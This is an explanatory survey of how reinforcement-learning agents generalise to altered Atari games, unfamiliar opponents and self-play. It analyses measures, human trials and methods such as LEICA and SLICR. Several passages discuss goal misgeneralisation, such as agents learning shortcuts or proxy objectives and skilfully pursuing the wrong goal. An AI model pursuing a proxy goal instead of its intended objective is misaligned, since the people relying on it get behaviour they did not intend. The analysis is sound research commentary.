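Blüml and colleagues tested 15 variants, each of a different game, on paid volunteers who had first learned the original. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played its variant for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers included 128 in the analysis (134 according to another passage in the paper), excluding those who had stopped playing properly or had technical problems. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants, which supports calling those 13 simplifications.

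Human players scored slightly lower on the Bank Heist variant and clearly lower on a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had memorised routes through the old maze, and they still count the new maze as a simplification. However, it doesn't meet their own definition, because people did worse on it.

Everyone in the trial played the original game first, so part of the improvement may come from practice. Participants could also learn from their mistakes during the 15 minutes on the variant, while an agent in a zero-shot test cannot. The trial is therefore good evidence that people can play a variant well, but weaker evidence that they can do so immediately.

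Random play scores higher on some variants than on the original game, and lower on others. In Asterix, an agent that presses buttons at random scores about 219 on the original and about 2,062 on a variant called Obelix, according to Blüml and colleagues. An agent that scored 2,000 on both would look stable, although on the variant it would be doing no better than chance. In River Raid, random play scores about 1,534 on the original but 520 when the player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles.

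Training a new agent on the variant shows what score the same learning method can reach there. In the 2024 HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained new agents on still-opponent Pong. These agents averaged 18.1 points, slightly more than the 16.0 that agents trained on the original game scored in that game. So the screen image contains everything an agent needs to beat the still opponent, and a low score by an agent trained on ordinary Pong must come from what it learned in ordinary Pong.

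Retraining can also fail on a playable variant. Agents trained on Donkey Kong without barrels scored 0, as did agents trained on Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts. People averaged 50,000 on the Donkey Kong variant and 12,200 on the Kangaroo variant. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never came across the reward for reaching the end of the level. A low score by a retrained agent therefore doesn't show that a variant is unplayable, though a high score does show that it is playable.

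A score reached by a person or a retrained agent shows only that the score is possible, and a better player might still beat it. In a few games, a tester can work out the best policy directly. In the berry game, the best policy is to visit six full, harmless bushes. In a small maze, a computer can calculate the shortest route to the goal. In the version of Freeway where all the cars stand still, the chicken can keep walking up.

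A tester who knows the original game's best policy can also run it on a variant to check whether the variant calls for new behaviour. If that policy is still the best one, a skilled agent has no reason to change its behaviour. For most Atari games nobody knows the best policy, so testers have to rely on people and retrained agents.

### Measuring the change in performance

Raw scores are hard to compare across games and variants. Blüml and colleagues therefore use a measure called performance change, which Delfosse and colleagues adopt in JAXtari:

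performance change = [(S_variant − R_variant) − (S_original − R_original)] / |S_original − R_original|

S is the agent's score and R is the score of random play on the same version of the game. The formula calculates the agent's lead over random play on each version, then divides the change in that lead by the original lead. A result of 0 means the lead is unchanged, and +1 means it has doubled. At −1 the agent does no better than random play, and below −1 it does worse.

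In Pong, for example, a player's score is the points they win minus the points they lose. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. The scores in this table are invented.

| Version of Pong | Agent | Random play | Agent's lead | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | −20 | 35 | – |
| Enemy stands still after its shot | −13 | −20 | 7 | −0.80 |
| Enemy often misses the ball | 15 | −6 | 21 | −0.40 |
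| Enemy often misses, agent plays perfectly | 21 | −6 | 27 | −0.23 |

Against the still enemy, the agent's lead over random play shrinks by four-fifths, from 35 to 7, which gives a relative change of (7 − 35) / 35 = −0.80.

The last two rows show a weakness in the measure. When the enemy often misses, the agent still scores 15, but random play improves by 14 points and the performance change falls to −0.40. Even an agent that wins every point gets −0.23, because the random score has risen and the maximum score hasn't. In a game with a maximum score, a simplification that helps random players can therefore make a flawless agent look worse. This doesn't affect the real still-opponent variant, where Blüml and colleagues measured a random score of −20.62, the same as on the original.

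The measure also becomes unstable if the agent was barely better than random on the original game. Suppose an agent scores −19 on the original, where random play scores −20. If it scores −17 on the variant and random play still scores −20, the performance change is +2, an apparent improvement of 200 per cent, although the score rose by only two points. A careful tester would publish the raw scores alongside the performance change.

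When results are averaged across games, a gain on one variant can hide a loss on another. In JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues therefore report both the average change and the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction. They also use the mean of the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme runs don't dominate.

### Changes that alter the aim

A variant can pass all these checks and still be hard to interpret. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some JAXtari modifications may change a game's objective, its difficulty or the best way to play it "in ways that make comparisons ambiguous". One Ms. Pac-Man variant gives no points for eating pellets and more for eating ghosts. An agent that goes on clearing pellets will score badly, but pellets were a large part of what its training rewarded. (Later experiments with penalties and altered rewards meet the same problem.)

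Changes to a game's appearance can be ambiguous too. One JAXtari modification swaps the colours of the enemies and the collectable items in Q\*bert but leaves the rules the same. Colour was a reasonable guide to danger in the original game, and a person who relied on it would also run into the enemies at first, so an agent that does this hasn't necessarily learned anything foolish. Recolouring the whole pyramid is a fairer test because the enemies and items look the same as before.

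Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for changes in appearance, game behavior and rewards, and for simplified and harder variants. They label each existing modification with the intended kind of change and its expected effect. These labels record what the designer meant to change, so the actual effect still needs to be checked, as it does for SMAC's enemy, which was labeled "very difficult".

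## Atari agents and human players on altered versions of the same game

Early zero-shot tests on Atari games used the console's built-in modes, which were mostly harder than the default game. Later studies used altered versions that people find easier.

### Harder modes

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained deep Q-network (DQN) agents for 50 million frames on the default versions of Freeway, HERO, Breakout and Space Invaders. DQN trains a network to predict the return from each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The researchers ran each trained agent for 100 episodes in other modes of its game. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch in each of those modes.

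In one Freeway mode, some cars speed up and slow down as they drive. Agents from the default game made 15.8 crossings there, against 29.9 for agents trained in that mode. When the shields in Space Invaders slid from side to side, agents from the default game scored 259 and newly trained ones 754. As Farebrother and colleagues point out, going up while avoiding cars is a good policy in every mode of Freeway, and DQN does not seem to have learned it. (Their text says that the mode with changing speeds uses the same pictures as the default game, but their list of modes suggests that it also adds buses and more traffic.)

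Agents trained on the default version of Freeway scored 0.1 in a faster mode with a harsher collision rule. Agents trained in that mode for 50 million frames did no better, scoring 0.0, so the result can't be used to judge how well skills from the default game transfer.

Farebrother and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that performance suffers elsewhere. One remedy, ℓ2 regularisation, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

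penalty = (λ/2) × (sum of the squared network weights)

A larger λ pushes the weights harder towards zero. The other remedy, dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's units during training so that the network cannot depend on just a few of them. Both helped DQN learn more general features. The paper stresses that agents that started from a regularised network needed much less practice to learn a new mode, which is useful but is not a zero-shot result because the agents still needed further training.

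In the same year, Witty and colleagues published *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which used an editable version of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The trained agents made poor decisions in positions that differed only slightly from those they reached in their own play, even though the researchers had not chosen these positions to make the agents fail.

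*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) also studied the console's game modes. Each mode combines a few design changes, such as moving shields and invisible aliens, so analysis of variance, a statistical method, can estimate how much each change and each combination contributes to the differences in score. Agents could transfer some of what they learned from the basic games, but interactions between changes explained much of the variation in how well this worked. An agent that copes with moving shields and invisible aliens separately may therefore still fail when a mode combines them.

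### Easier versions

Blüml and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation by choosing mostly variants that should be easier. They tested six learning algorithms. DQN and three algorithms based on it, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN, predict returns, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. IMPALA also gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. The researchers trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others already trained, so the agents differ in more than their algorithms.

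Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of one original game. It was then tested on 30 episodes of every version. At each step, there was a 25 per cent chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action, a standard precaution against memorised sequences of moves. The tests covered 17 games, although C51 agents were available for only 12. The paper's text gives a total of 30 variants, but its list and the caption of its main figure both have 32.

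In the trial with human players described earlier, eight or nine people played each of 15 games and one variant of it. The table shows average scores on the original game and then on the variant.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
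| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

When the traffic in Freeway was stopped, crossing the road took no skill, and people doubled their score. DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored 0, and M-DQN averaged less than half a crossing, although all four had made between 27 and 34 crossings in normal traffic. In the altered version of Pong, the scores of every algorithm except IMPALA fell to between −13 and −18.

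These results compare changes in score, but the absolute scores show a different pattern. On still-opponent Pong, most of the agents did only slightly worse than the people, and IMPALA did 18 points better. In Space Invaders, all five agents tested still outscored the people after the shields had moved. People beat every agent on 8 of the 15 variants, clearly on five (those of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest) and narrowly on the other three. The participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas an agent that already scores 99 out of 100 in Boxing can hardly score higher.

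Besides practising on the variant, people had help from the instructions. In the example for Freeway, players are told that all the cars have stopped, while the agents had only the screen to work from. Still, people improved enough in some games to leave little doubt that the variant is easier. In Freeway, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their scores are 12 to 22 on the original game and 32 to 39 on the variant. In Pong the intervals overlap, so the better evidence that the variant is easy is that retrained agents play it well.

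Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants because most agents did badly on them while people could be expected to cope, so they are not a fair sample of easier games either. Agents sometimes scored much higher on other simplified variants. When the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stood still, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000, although PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000. The study shows that agents that have mastered a game can fail badly on an easier version, but not how often they do.

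### How IMPALA stays above human level while losing most of its score

Blüml and colleagues report that IMPALA's average over all the variants is above human level. They also report that it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human trial. Both statements can be true because they use different yardsticks. The loss is the performance change described earlier, which compares an agent with its own score on the original game. The average uses a human-normalised score:

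human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (expert's score − random score)

A result of 1 means the agent matches the experts, who were professional game testers from an earlier study. They were far better than the people in the trial. At Pong, for example, the experts averaged 14.6 and the participants −15.2.

In Breakout, IMPALA scored 303 on the original game and 76 when the paddle and ball were red, a drop of about 75 per cent. Its normalised score fell from 10.5 to 2.6, which is still well above human level because the human expert scored only 30.5.

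Averaging hides more of the losses. The study first averages the variants of each game. IMPALA failed when its boxer turned red, with a normalised score of −0.3, but scored 7.8 when the two boxers swapped places, so its average for Boxing is 3.8. The study then discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. A complete failure usually counts as roughly 0, while a success can count as 4 or 5, so a few strong games can outweigh many failures. Applying this method to the published scores gives IMPALA an average of roughly 1.5, although its average score on the variants was below the expert's in 10 of the 17 games.

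One of IMPALA's ten large losses is also doubtful. In Bowling, its score rose from 45 to 62 when only the top two pins were in play. The performance change is negative because the random player scored even higher, with 63 on the original and 90 on the variant. The random score of 63 is suspicious, since the earlier study reported 23.

IMPALA's strong results in Pong and Freeway remain unexplained. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and its smoother policy updates may help, but they did not test this. Its network design is another possible explanation. According to the main text, only IMPALA used a more complex network, but according to the appendix, the PPO agents had similar image-processing layers. If the appendix is right, those layers cannot explain why IMPALA coped with the motionless opponent in Pong and PPO did not.

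### The Pong shortcut and agents that see objects

Pong agents can judge the ball's height from the enemy paddle, which normally follows the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would still learn this shortcut if it saw the game differently. They trained PPO agents on several kinds of input. Some agents saw the objects on a blank background, and others saw only a rectangle where each object was. Another group received a separate layer for each kind of object, with the ball on one and the enemy paddle on another. The last group received a list of numbers, such as each object's position and size, instead of a picture.

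All the agents reached the maximum score of 21 on ordinary Pong, but they did very differently on the variants.

| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale picture | 21 | −4 | – |
| Objects on a blank background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Plain rectangles | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Rectangles shaded by kind of object | 21 | 8 | 21 |
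| One layer for each kind of object | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −21 |

Earlier work had argued that agents needed a symbolic description of the objects to avoid the shortcut. Here, agents with such a description lost all or almost all points on both variants. The description lists the enemy's height as a single number, which probably makes the shortcut very easy to learn.

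Hiding the enemy paddle did not lower the score of any agent that saw masked pictures, but most of these agents lost points when the paddle was visible and stood still. They may still have relied on the paddle to some extent, since a still paddle gives misleading information while a hidden one gives none. Their results also varied widely, with a confidence interval of −2 to 20 for the agents that saw plain rectangles.

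The paper's explanation is that this type of network processes neighbouring pixels together. The ball comes close to the agent's paddle and the enemy never does, so a network shown only the objects may learn more easily to rely on the ball. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it separately.

Removing the background also helped in other games when only the colours changed. In the study with human players, Blüml and colleagues found that recolouring River Raid cut the ordinary PPO agent's score from 16,186 to 368, while an agent that saw only rectangles went from 7,958 to 7,850. This is what one would expect, because the rectangles carry no colour. (The agents with masked pictures had trained for only 40 million frames, a fifth as long as the ordinary PPO agents, so differences in their original scores mean little.)

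Agents that saw simplified images still did poorly when the layout or movement changed. When the boxers swapped places, the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to 57, while the score of the agent that saw rectangles fell from 96 to −65. With the cars stopped in Freeway, agents that saw masked objects and agents that saw plain rectangles both scored 0.

A mask can create a new weakness. The masks for River Raid remove the river, including the banks that the player must not hit. In the masking study by Blüml and colleagues, all the agents scored about 8,000 on the original game. On a variant with a straight river, the agent with the full picture scored 6,689, while those with masked pictures scored between 2,705 and 2,932, probably because they had memorised where the banks were.

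Decision-tree agents did better when the rules of movement changed. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, that ends in an action. In the study with human players, agents of this kind, called SCoBots, lost less than 30 per cent of their score on 9 of the 15 games. With the cars stopped in Freeway, they made 41 crossings, up from 30. However, their scores on the original games were often lower. In Breakout they scored 21 whatever the colours, while the ordinary PPO agent scored 391 on the original game.

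In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) focus on the format with one layer per kind of object. They report that it makes agents substantially more robust in zero-shot tests while keeping their scores on the original games competitive. Adding these layers to the ordinary picture also made agents more robust than using the picture alone, and the agents needed less experience to learn. The layers are practical because they work with standard networks, but someone still has to detect the objects and decide which kinds there are. The 2025 results also suggest that the gains will be smaller when the game's behaviour changes than when its colours do.

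### A wider set of changes

The JAXtari study extends the evidence to rewritten games and many more modifications. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, including Pong, Freeway, Breakout, Seaquest and Tennis. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, or about 40 million frames. They repeated the training three times per game, then tested each agent on the modified versions for 10 episodes without further training.

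Scores fell on most of the modified games. In several games, the agents failed even when the modification simplified the game or changed only the graphics. In Freeway, for instance, one modification turns the cars into bicycles and another turns the chicken into a frog.

The results are less informative about how serious the failures were. Delfosse and colleagues infer consistent collapses from the large average size of the changes, but that measure counts large gains and large losses alike. The 15 games also include Montezuma's Revenge, in which PPO rarely finds any reward, so its performance there could hardly fall. No human players tried the modifications, and the agents trained without randomly repeated actions, which may have made it easier for them to depend on exact timing. The study is good evidence that the earlier failures were not limited to one set of variants, but only for one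 algorithm and a fairly short training run.

### Does failing an easier game show a wrong objective?

Blüml and colleagues conclude from their results that the agents learned "misaligned" policies, but an agent could fail on an easier variant for several reasons. The screen may look unlike anything it met in training, it may depend on a shortcut that no longer works, or it may be skilfully pursuing a proxy objective. Only the last counts as goal misgeneralisation. Blüml and colleagues accept that a drop in performance on a harder variant could come from "bad adaptation capabilities", but this is also possible when the variant is easier for people.

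Recolouring is the least informative change for working out what goal an agent was pursuing. A network that has only controlled a white boxer may produce more or less arbitrary actions when the boxer turns red. This failure is a real weakness, but it gives no reason to think the network was pursuing anything other than winning.

In Space Invaders, moving the shields one pixel to the right, a change people often do not notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314. Moving them three pixels cut it to 475. The network more likely depended on the exact position of things on the screen than pursued a proxy objective, since it is hard to think of one that would make a single pixel matter so much. The size of a fall in score therefore cannot show whether an agent has the wrong objective.

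In Freeway, motionless traffic is not enough to explain why PPO and M-DQN failed in the main variant. The agents see the last four frames, and in training the cars always moved between frames, so a road full of stopped cars is new to them. But another variant also stops every car, apparently at the edge of the screen, and there PPO made 39 crossings and M-DQN 40, more than either made in normal traffic. The position of the cars therefore matters too. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, with 35 crossings in the main variant and only 11 when the cars stopped at the edge.

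Perhaps PPO and M-DQN had learned to wait whenever a car was close to the chicken's path. That rule is sensible in moving traffic, but it would make them wait forever beside a parked car. An agent with this rule could still have crossing the road as its learned objective, in which case its failure to cross would be a capability failure.

Still-opponent Pong is stronger evidence against unfamiliar pictures as the cause. Both paddles and the ball look the same as before, and only the relation between the enemy paddle and the ball has changed. The evidence is clearest for the agents that received a list of numbers instead of a picture. They lost every point even though each number could stay within its usual range, which strongly suggests that they depended on the enemy paddle. The evidence is a little weaker for agents that saw the full picture, because a paddle far from the ball is still unusual.

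A tester could separate the two explanations by watching where the agent moves. An agent that relies on the shortcut should go to the height suggested by the enemy paddle, while an agent that fails because the picture is unfamiliar should show no particular tendency to go there. The tester could also make the enemy paddle move oddly while keeping its link to the ball, for example by having it follow the ball in sudden jumps. A jumping paddle can be just as unfamiliar as a still one, so if an agent plays well against the first but not the second, the missing link is the better explanation.

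Even a confirmed shortcut does not amount to a wrong objective. To show that, researchers would have to see the agent doing something else well, as when the CoinRun agent ran skilfully past the coin. Most of the Atari results consist only of scores. (Kangaroo, where agents prefer punching monkeys to rescuing the joey, is a better candidate and comes up with altered rewards.)

In Fishing Derby, two players sit on opposite sides of a lake and compete to catch fish. One variant swaps the fish on the player's side with those on the opponent's side, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. DQN's score fell from 32 to −90 and PPO's from 41 to −98, while i-DQN still scored 20 and IMPALA 27. Recordings of the failing agents could help explain the drop. If they showed the agents skilfully lowering their lines to where the fish used to be, that would be evidence of a proxy objective. If the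 lines wandered or never reached the water, the failure would be another loss of skill.

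## Agents facing opponents they did not train against

A new opponent can change a game more than new colours or stopped cars do, because the opponent helps determine which positions the agent faces. If the agent loses, the new opponent may have been better or only unfamiliar. These explanations are easiest to tell apart in a game that mathematicians have solved.

### Doing worse against an easier attacker

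Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, trained agents on a game of this kind. An attacker has pieces on levels numbered 0 to K and wins by getting one piece to the top level. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The defender wins by destroying all the pieces.

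If the defender chose sets by tossing a coin, a piece on level i would have to survive K − i tosses to reach the top. Its chance of doing so is 2^−(K − i). Adding up these chances gives the potential of a position:

φ = sum over all pieces of 2^−(K − level of the piece)

Joel Spencer proved in 1994 that the defender can always win if φ starts below 1, and that the attacker can always win otherwise. The defender only has to destroy whichever set has the higher potential.

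For example, suppose the top level is 5 and the attacker offers a choice between one piece on level 4, worth 1/2, and three pieces on level 2, worth 3/8 in total. A defender who counts pieces will destroy the three and lose at once, because the remaining piece moves up to level 5. A defender who compares potentials will destroy the single piece instead. The other three then move up to level 3, where they are worth 3/4 in total, and the defender can still win.

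A defender that had learned this rule would beat any attacker. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders from a starting potential of 0.95 against an optimal attacker, which splits the pieces as evenly as possible. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that split the pieces unevenly, with only 10 to 40 per cent of the potential in the smaller set. The defenders did clearly worse against the second attacker, even though it is easier to beat in theory.

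This may be because a defender that has met only near-even splits has had little practice with the choices that matter most against the easier attacker. If the optimal attacker splits a potential of 0.95 exactly in half, the defender's choice makes no difference, because either option leaves 0.475, which doubles to 0.95 when the surviving pieces move up. But if the smaller set holds a tenth of the potential, destroying the larger set reduces the total to 0.19, while destroying the smaller one raises it to 1.71 and lets the attacker force a win.

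The trained defenders made mistakes in even simpler cases. Given a choice between a set with one piece and an empty set, they sometimes destroyed the empty set, more often in games with more levels.

### Stronger or only different

An agent may lose to a new opponent because the opponent is stronger, meaning it would also do better against other players, or because it leads the agent into positions the agent hasn't practised. When both are true, it is hard to tell which one caused the defeat. The uneven attacker was unfamiliar but not stronger, so, as with the simplified Atari games, difficulty could not explain the drop in performance.

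In another experiment by Raghu and colleagues, defenders that trained from higher starting potentials, which leave less room for error, did better when later tested on other hard positions, at a potential of 0.99. Training against the best attacker, however, did not prepare defenders for a weaker attacker with a different style.

In some games it makes little sense to rank opponents by strength at all. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Researchers call such a game non-transitive, and they describe how badly a player could lose in it with a quantity called exploitability:

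exploitability of a policy = (best average score that any opponent can get against it) − (that opponent's score if both sides played perfectly)

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can win every round by picking paper. A player who picks rock or paper by coin toss has an exploitability of 0.5, and one who picks all three equally often at random has an exploitability of 0. The player who always picks rock would still have a perfect record if every opponent so far had picked scissors.

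Testing an agent against one new opponent measures only how well it plays against that opponent. To estimate exploitability, a tester has to search for the opponent that does the most damage to the agent, usually by training one. An agent that does well against the first opponent can still do terribly against the one found by searching.

### New enemies in StarCraft

StarCraft researchers initially discouraged changes of opponent. In the instructions for their benchmark SMAC, Samvelyan and colleagues told users not to modify the map files or change the difficulty of the game's computer player. They wanted every team to face the same conditions so that researchers could compare learning methods fairly. (Changing the difficulty would have achieved nothing anyway, since Michalski and colleagues found that the setting had no effect on the enemy.)

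Later researchers replaced the enemy instead. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) adapted SMAC so that both armies could learn at the same time. Deng and colleagues released SMAC-HARD in 2024. According to *MARPO* (2025), which used it to test a new learning method, SMAC-HARD has several enemy scripts, switches between them at random and lets learned teams fight each other.

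The most detailed results come from *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, November 2026). It used SMAX, a fast remake of SMAC in which researchers can easily rewrite the enemy's behaviour. Teams trained against the usual enemy with one of two standard methods, either MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, or QMIX, which predicts the team's return by combining a prediction for each soldier. With both methods, teams won almost every battle against that enemy, but their win rates collapsed when it followed a different strategy.

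An obvious remedy is to train against many enemies. Kim and colleagues built a set of enemy strategies from five settings: whether the enemy shoots, whom it attacks, whether it sticks with a target, how it moves, and how it picks a target to move towards. These settings give 63 strategies, which combine with three starting distances between the armies to make 189 versions of the enemy. The researchers trained teams on some versions and tested them on others, without further training.

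In one comparison, MAPPO and QMIX won about 60 per cent of battles against the enemies they had trained on but only about 20 per cent against new ones, even though their training was varied. The researchers also gave MAPPO an extra network that summarises the battle so far, so that the team could recognise the kind of enemy it faced, but this narrowed the gap only slightly.

### Rewarding influence over the enemy

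Kim and colleagues argue that recognising an enemy doesn't tell a team what to do about it. Their method, LEICA, adds a reward for actions that affect how the enemy responds. It works in four steps:

1. LEICA separates the quantities that the team's actions change immediately from those that depend mainly on the enemy. When the researchers made this split by hand, the first group contained the team's own positions, its weapons' reload times and the enemy's health. The second group contained the enemy's positions, its reload times and the team's own health. LEICA can also make the split automatically, by training a network to predict the next state and checking which predictions change when one soldier acts differently.
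2. For each soldier, a network summarises the battle so far, and another network uses the summary to predict the enemy's next response.
3. LEICA calculates how much a small change in each quantity of the first group would alter that prediction. It combines the result with a measure of how much the quantity affects the team's expected return. Early in training, influence over the enemy counts for more, and later the expected return does.
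4. Each soldier earns a bonus for actions that change the important quantities by more than its usual actions would.

The reward for one soldier is therefore

reward = team's reward + λ × (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the importance of the first quantity, Δ₁ is how much more the chosen action changes it than the soldier's average action would, and λ sets the size of the bonus. If the enemy chases whichever soldier is closest, for instance, the soldiers' positions have large weights. Soldiers then earn a bonus for moving more than usual, which gives them practice at leading the enemy around. In battles between three soldiers with guns and six swordsmen, the largest weights were on the soldiers' positions early in training and shifted towards the enemy's health later.

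The table shows the percentage of battles won against enemies from training and against new enemies. Each figure is an average over five types of battle, with eight training runs for each type.

| Method | 3 enemies in training, 3 new | 10 in training, 5 new | 30 in training, 10 new |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 63.7 → 61.5 | 58.3 → 16.8 | 52.2 → 23.4 |
| MAPPO | 75.7 → 66.5 | 53.7 → 19.7 | 53.5 → 17.2 |
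| MAPPO with a summary of the battle | 83.3 → 75.2 | 56.4 → 27.0 | 53.6 → 18.2 |
| LEICA | 94.9 → 89.4 | 76.1 → 55.1 | 63.5 → 33.9 |

Averaged over all three columns, LEICA won 59.5 per cent of battles against new enemies, compared with 34.5 per cent for MAPPO. Against familiar enemies, LEICA won 78.2 per cent and MAPPO 61.0 per cent. Much of LEICA's gain against new enemies therefore came from playing better in general, but the gap between familiar and new enemies also shrank, from about 27 points to about 19. After training against 30 enemies, LEICA still lost two-thirds of its battles against new ones.

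The bonus seems to matter more than the ability to recognise the enemy. When Kim and colleagues removed the bonus from the version with the hand-made split but kept the summaries, the win rate against new enemies in the middle column's setting fell from 56.5 to 28.1 per cent. A more general approach, training a team to withstand disturbed actions, did worse than ordinary MAPPO against both familiar and new enemies.

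In the table, teams with more varied training did worse against new enemies, but each column uses different test enemies, and some are probably harder than others. In the last column, 5 of the 30 training enemies never shoot and another 10 move at random, while all 10 test enemies shoot and only one moves at random. The middle column has a similar imbalance, but the first column, where the gap between training and test results is small, does not. Part of the gap may therefore be due to stronger enemies rather than unfamiliar ones. Training a team directly on the test enemies would show how much.

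The test enemies can also be very similar to the training enemies, since an enemy can count as new if it differs from a training enemy in just one setting. All the test enemies follow fixed scripts, reacting to what the team does but not learning from it.

### Opponents that have learned to play

Another study from November 2026, *SLICR* by Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, used opponents that had learned to play. The researchers trained enemy teams with several standard methods for an extended version of SMAC-HARD, and added the game's own computer player as another opponent. In the harder of their two tests, the agents faced only opponents they had not trained against.

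The SLICR method starts from a formal statement of what the agents should achieve. The aim can be either to find a single policy that succeeds against every opponent or to find a good response to each opponent. In the SLICR paper's example, a ship has to sail around a small grid without meeting a pirate. No single route is safe, since a pirate could be waiting on it, but for every plan the pirate might follow, there is a route that avoids the pirate.

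SLICR trains a network to summarise what the agent has seen so far. The summary must contain enough information to reconstruct what the opponents saw and did, and to predict their next few actions. The agent's policy uses this summary and the agent's own observations to choose a response. The reward measures how close the agents have come to satisfying the formal statement. During training, a filter discards experience against opponents that act at random, because that experience could mislead the agents.

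Rafieioskouei and colleagues compared SLICR with LIAM, an earlier method that also models opponents, in three small StarCraft battles. SLICR won 98 to 100 per cent of the time against familiar opponents and 86 to 98 per cent against new ones. The difference between the two methods was largest in a three-against-three battle, where SLICR won roughly 90 per cent of the time against new opponents and LIAM hardly ever won.

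LIAM's failure is weak evidence of a particular problem with unfamiliar opponents, because in the same battle it reached only about 40 per cent against opponents it had trained with. Training lasted at most a million steps, so LIAM may not have had enough time to learn. SLICR's win rates are not comparable with LEICA's, because SLICR's battles were small and evenly matched, while LEICA's teams were always outnumbered.

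SLICR aims to train both a single policy for all opponents and responses tailored to particular opponents. In the StarCraft battles, the single policy did almost as well as the tailored responses, winning 87 to 92 per cent of the time against new opponents. But tailoring helped much more in a football game, where an attacker had to outrun its pursuers and beat the goalkeeper. Against new opponents, the attacker scored 37 goals in 100 attempts when it tailored its play and 14 when it did not. Adapting to an opponent is apparently worthwhile only in games where no single way of playing works well against everyone. The tailored policies also used larger networks, which may account for some of the difference.

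### Practising against earlier versions of oneself

Writing scripts for dozens of opponents is a lot of work, and the scripts may still miss important strategies. In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself, usually from earlier in training, so its opponents improve as it does.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) measured what self-play added in a simulated game between two robot arms. One agent trained only against the baseline player that the organisers of a robot competition supplied. Another trained against a pool that started with the baseline and 24 saved agents with balanced, aggressive or defensive styles. Every 1,000 episodes, a copy of the learning agent replaced a random member of the pool. The first two rows of the table give average scores over 20 matches of 15 minutes each.

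| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent without self-play against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Agent with self-play against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Agent without self-play against agent with self-play | 0.7 to 14.3 |

Testing only against the baseline would have favoured the wrong agent. The agent trained without self-play beat the baseline by more than twice the self-play agent's margin, but it performed very poorly against a better-prepared opponent. Orsula had hoped the learning method would prevent this weakness, because it builds a model of the game and practises on varied sequences that the model generates. The result counts against that idea, since the model had learned only from games against the baseline.

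The match does not show how much of the defeat came from unfamiliarity. The agent trained with self-play was probably a stronger player overall, and it had practised against both the baseline and aggressive opponents. Testing each agent against a third opponent that neither had met would be fairer.

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a DQN agent that trained against Pong's built-in opponent and learned to exploit it with a "kill shot", aimed towards the top or bottom of the screen, which the opponent could not return. This weakness differs from the reliance on the enemy paddle that the still-opponent variant exposed, but both come from practising against one predictable player.

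He and colleagues tried two forms of self-play. In Pool, the agent played against a random choice from its five most recent saved versions, with a new version added every 250,000 steps. In Chainer, it played only against its immediate predecessor. Once the agent could beat that predecessor by an average of 15 points, it became the next opponent.

The final Pool agent beat the standard DQN agent by an average of 20.4 points, and the seventh Chainer agent beat it by 20. The standard agent had trained for 45 million steps and the Pool agent for only 25 million, so longer training can't explain the Pool agent's win. The Pool result is better evidence that an agent can handle new opponents, because the first Chainer agent had trained specifically to beat the standard agent.

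The researchers then trained new opponents against frozen copies of each agent to see how hard each one was to beat. Against the standard agent, the new opponents were winning 21–0 within about a million steps. The self-play agents were harder to beat, and later versions were harder than earlier ones.

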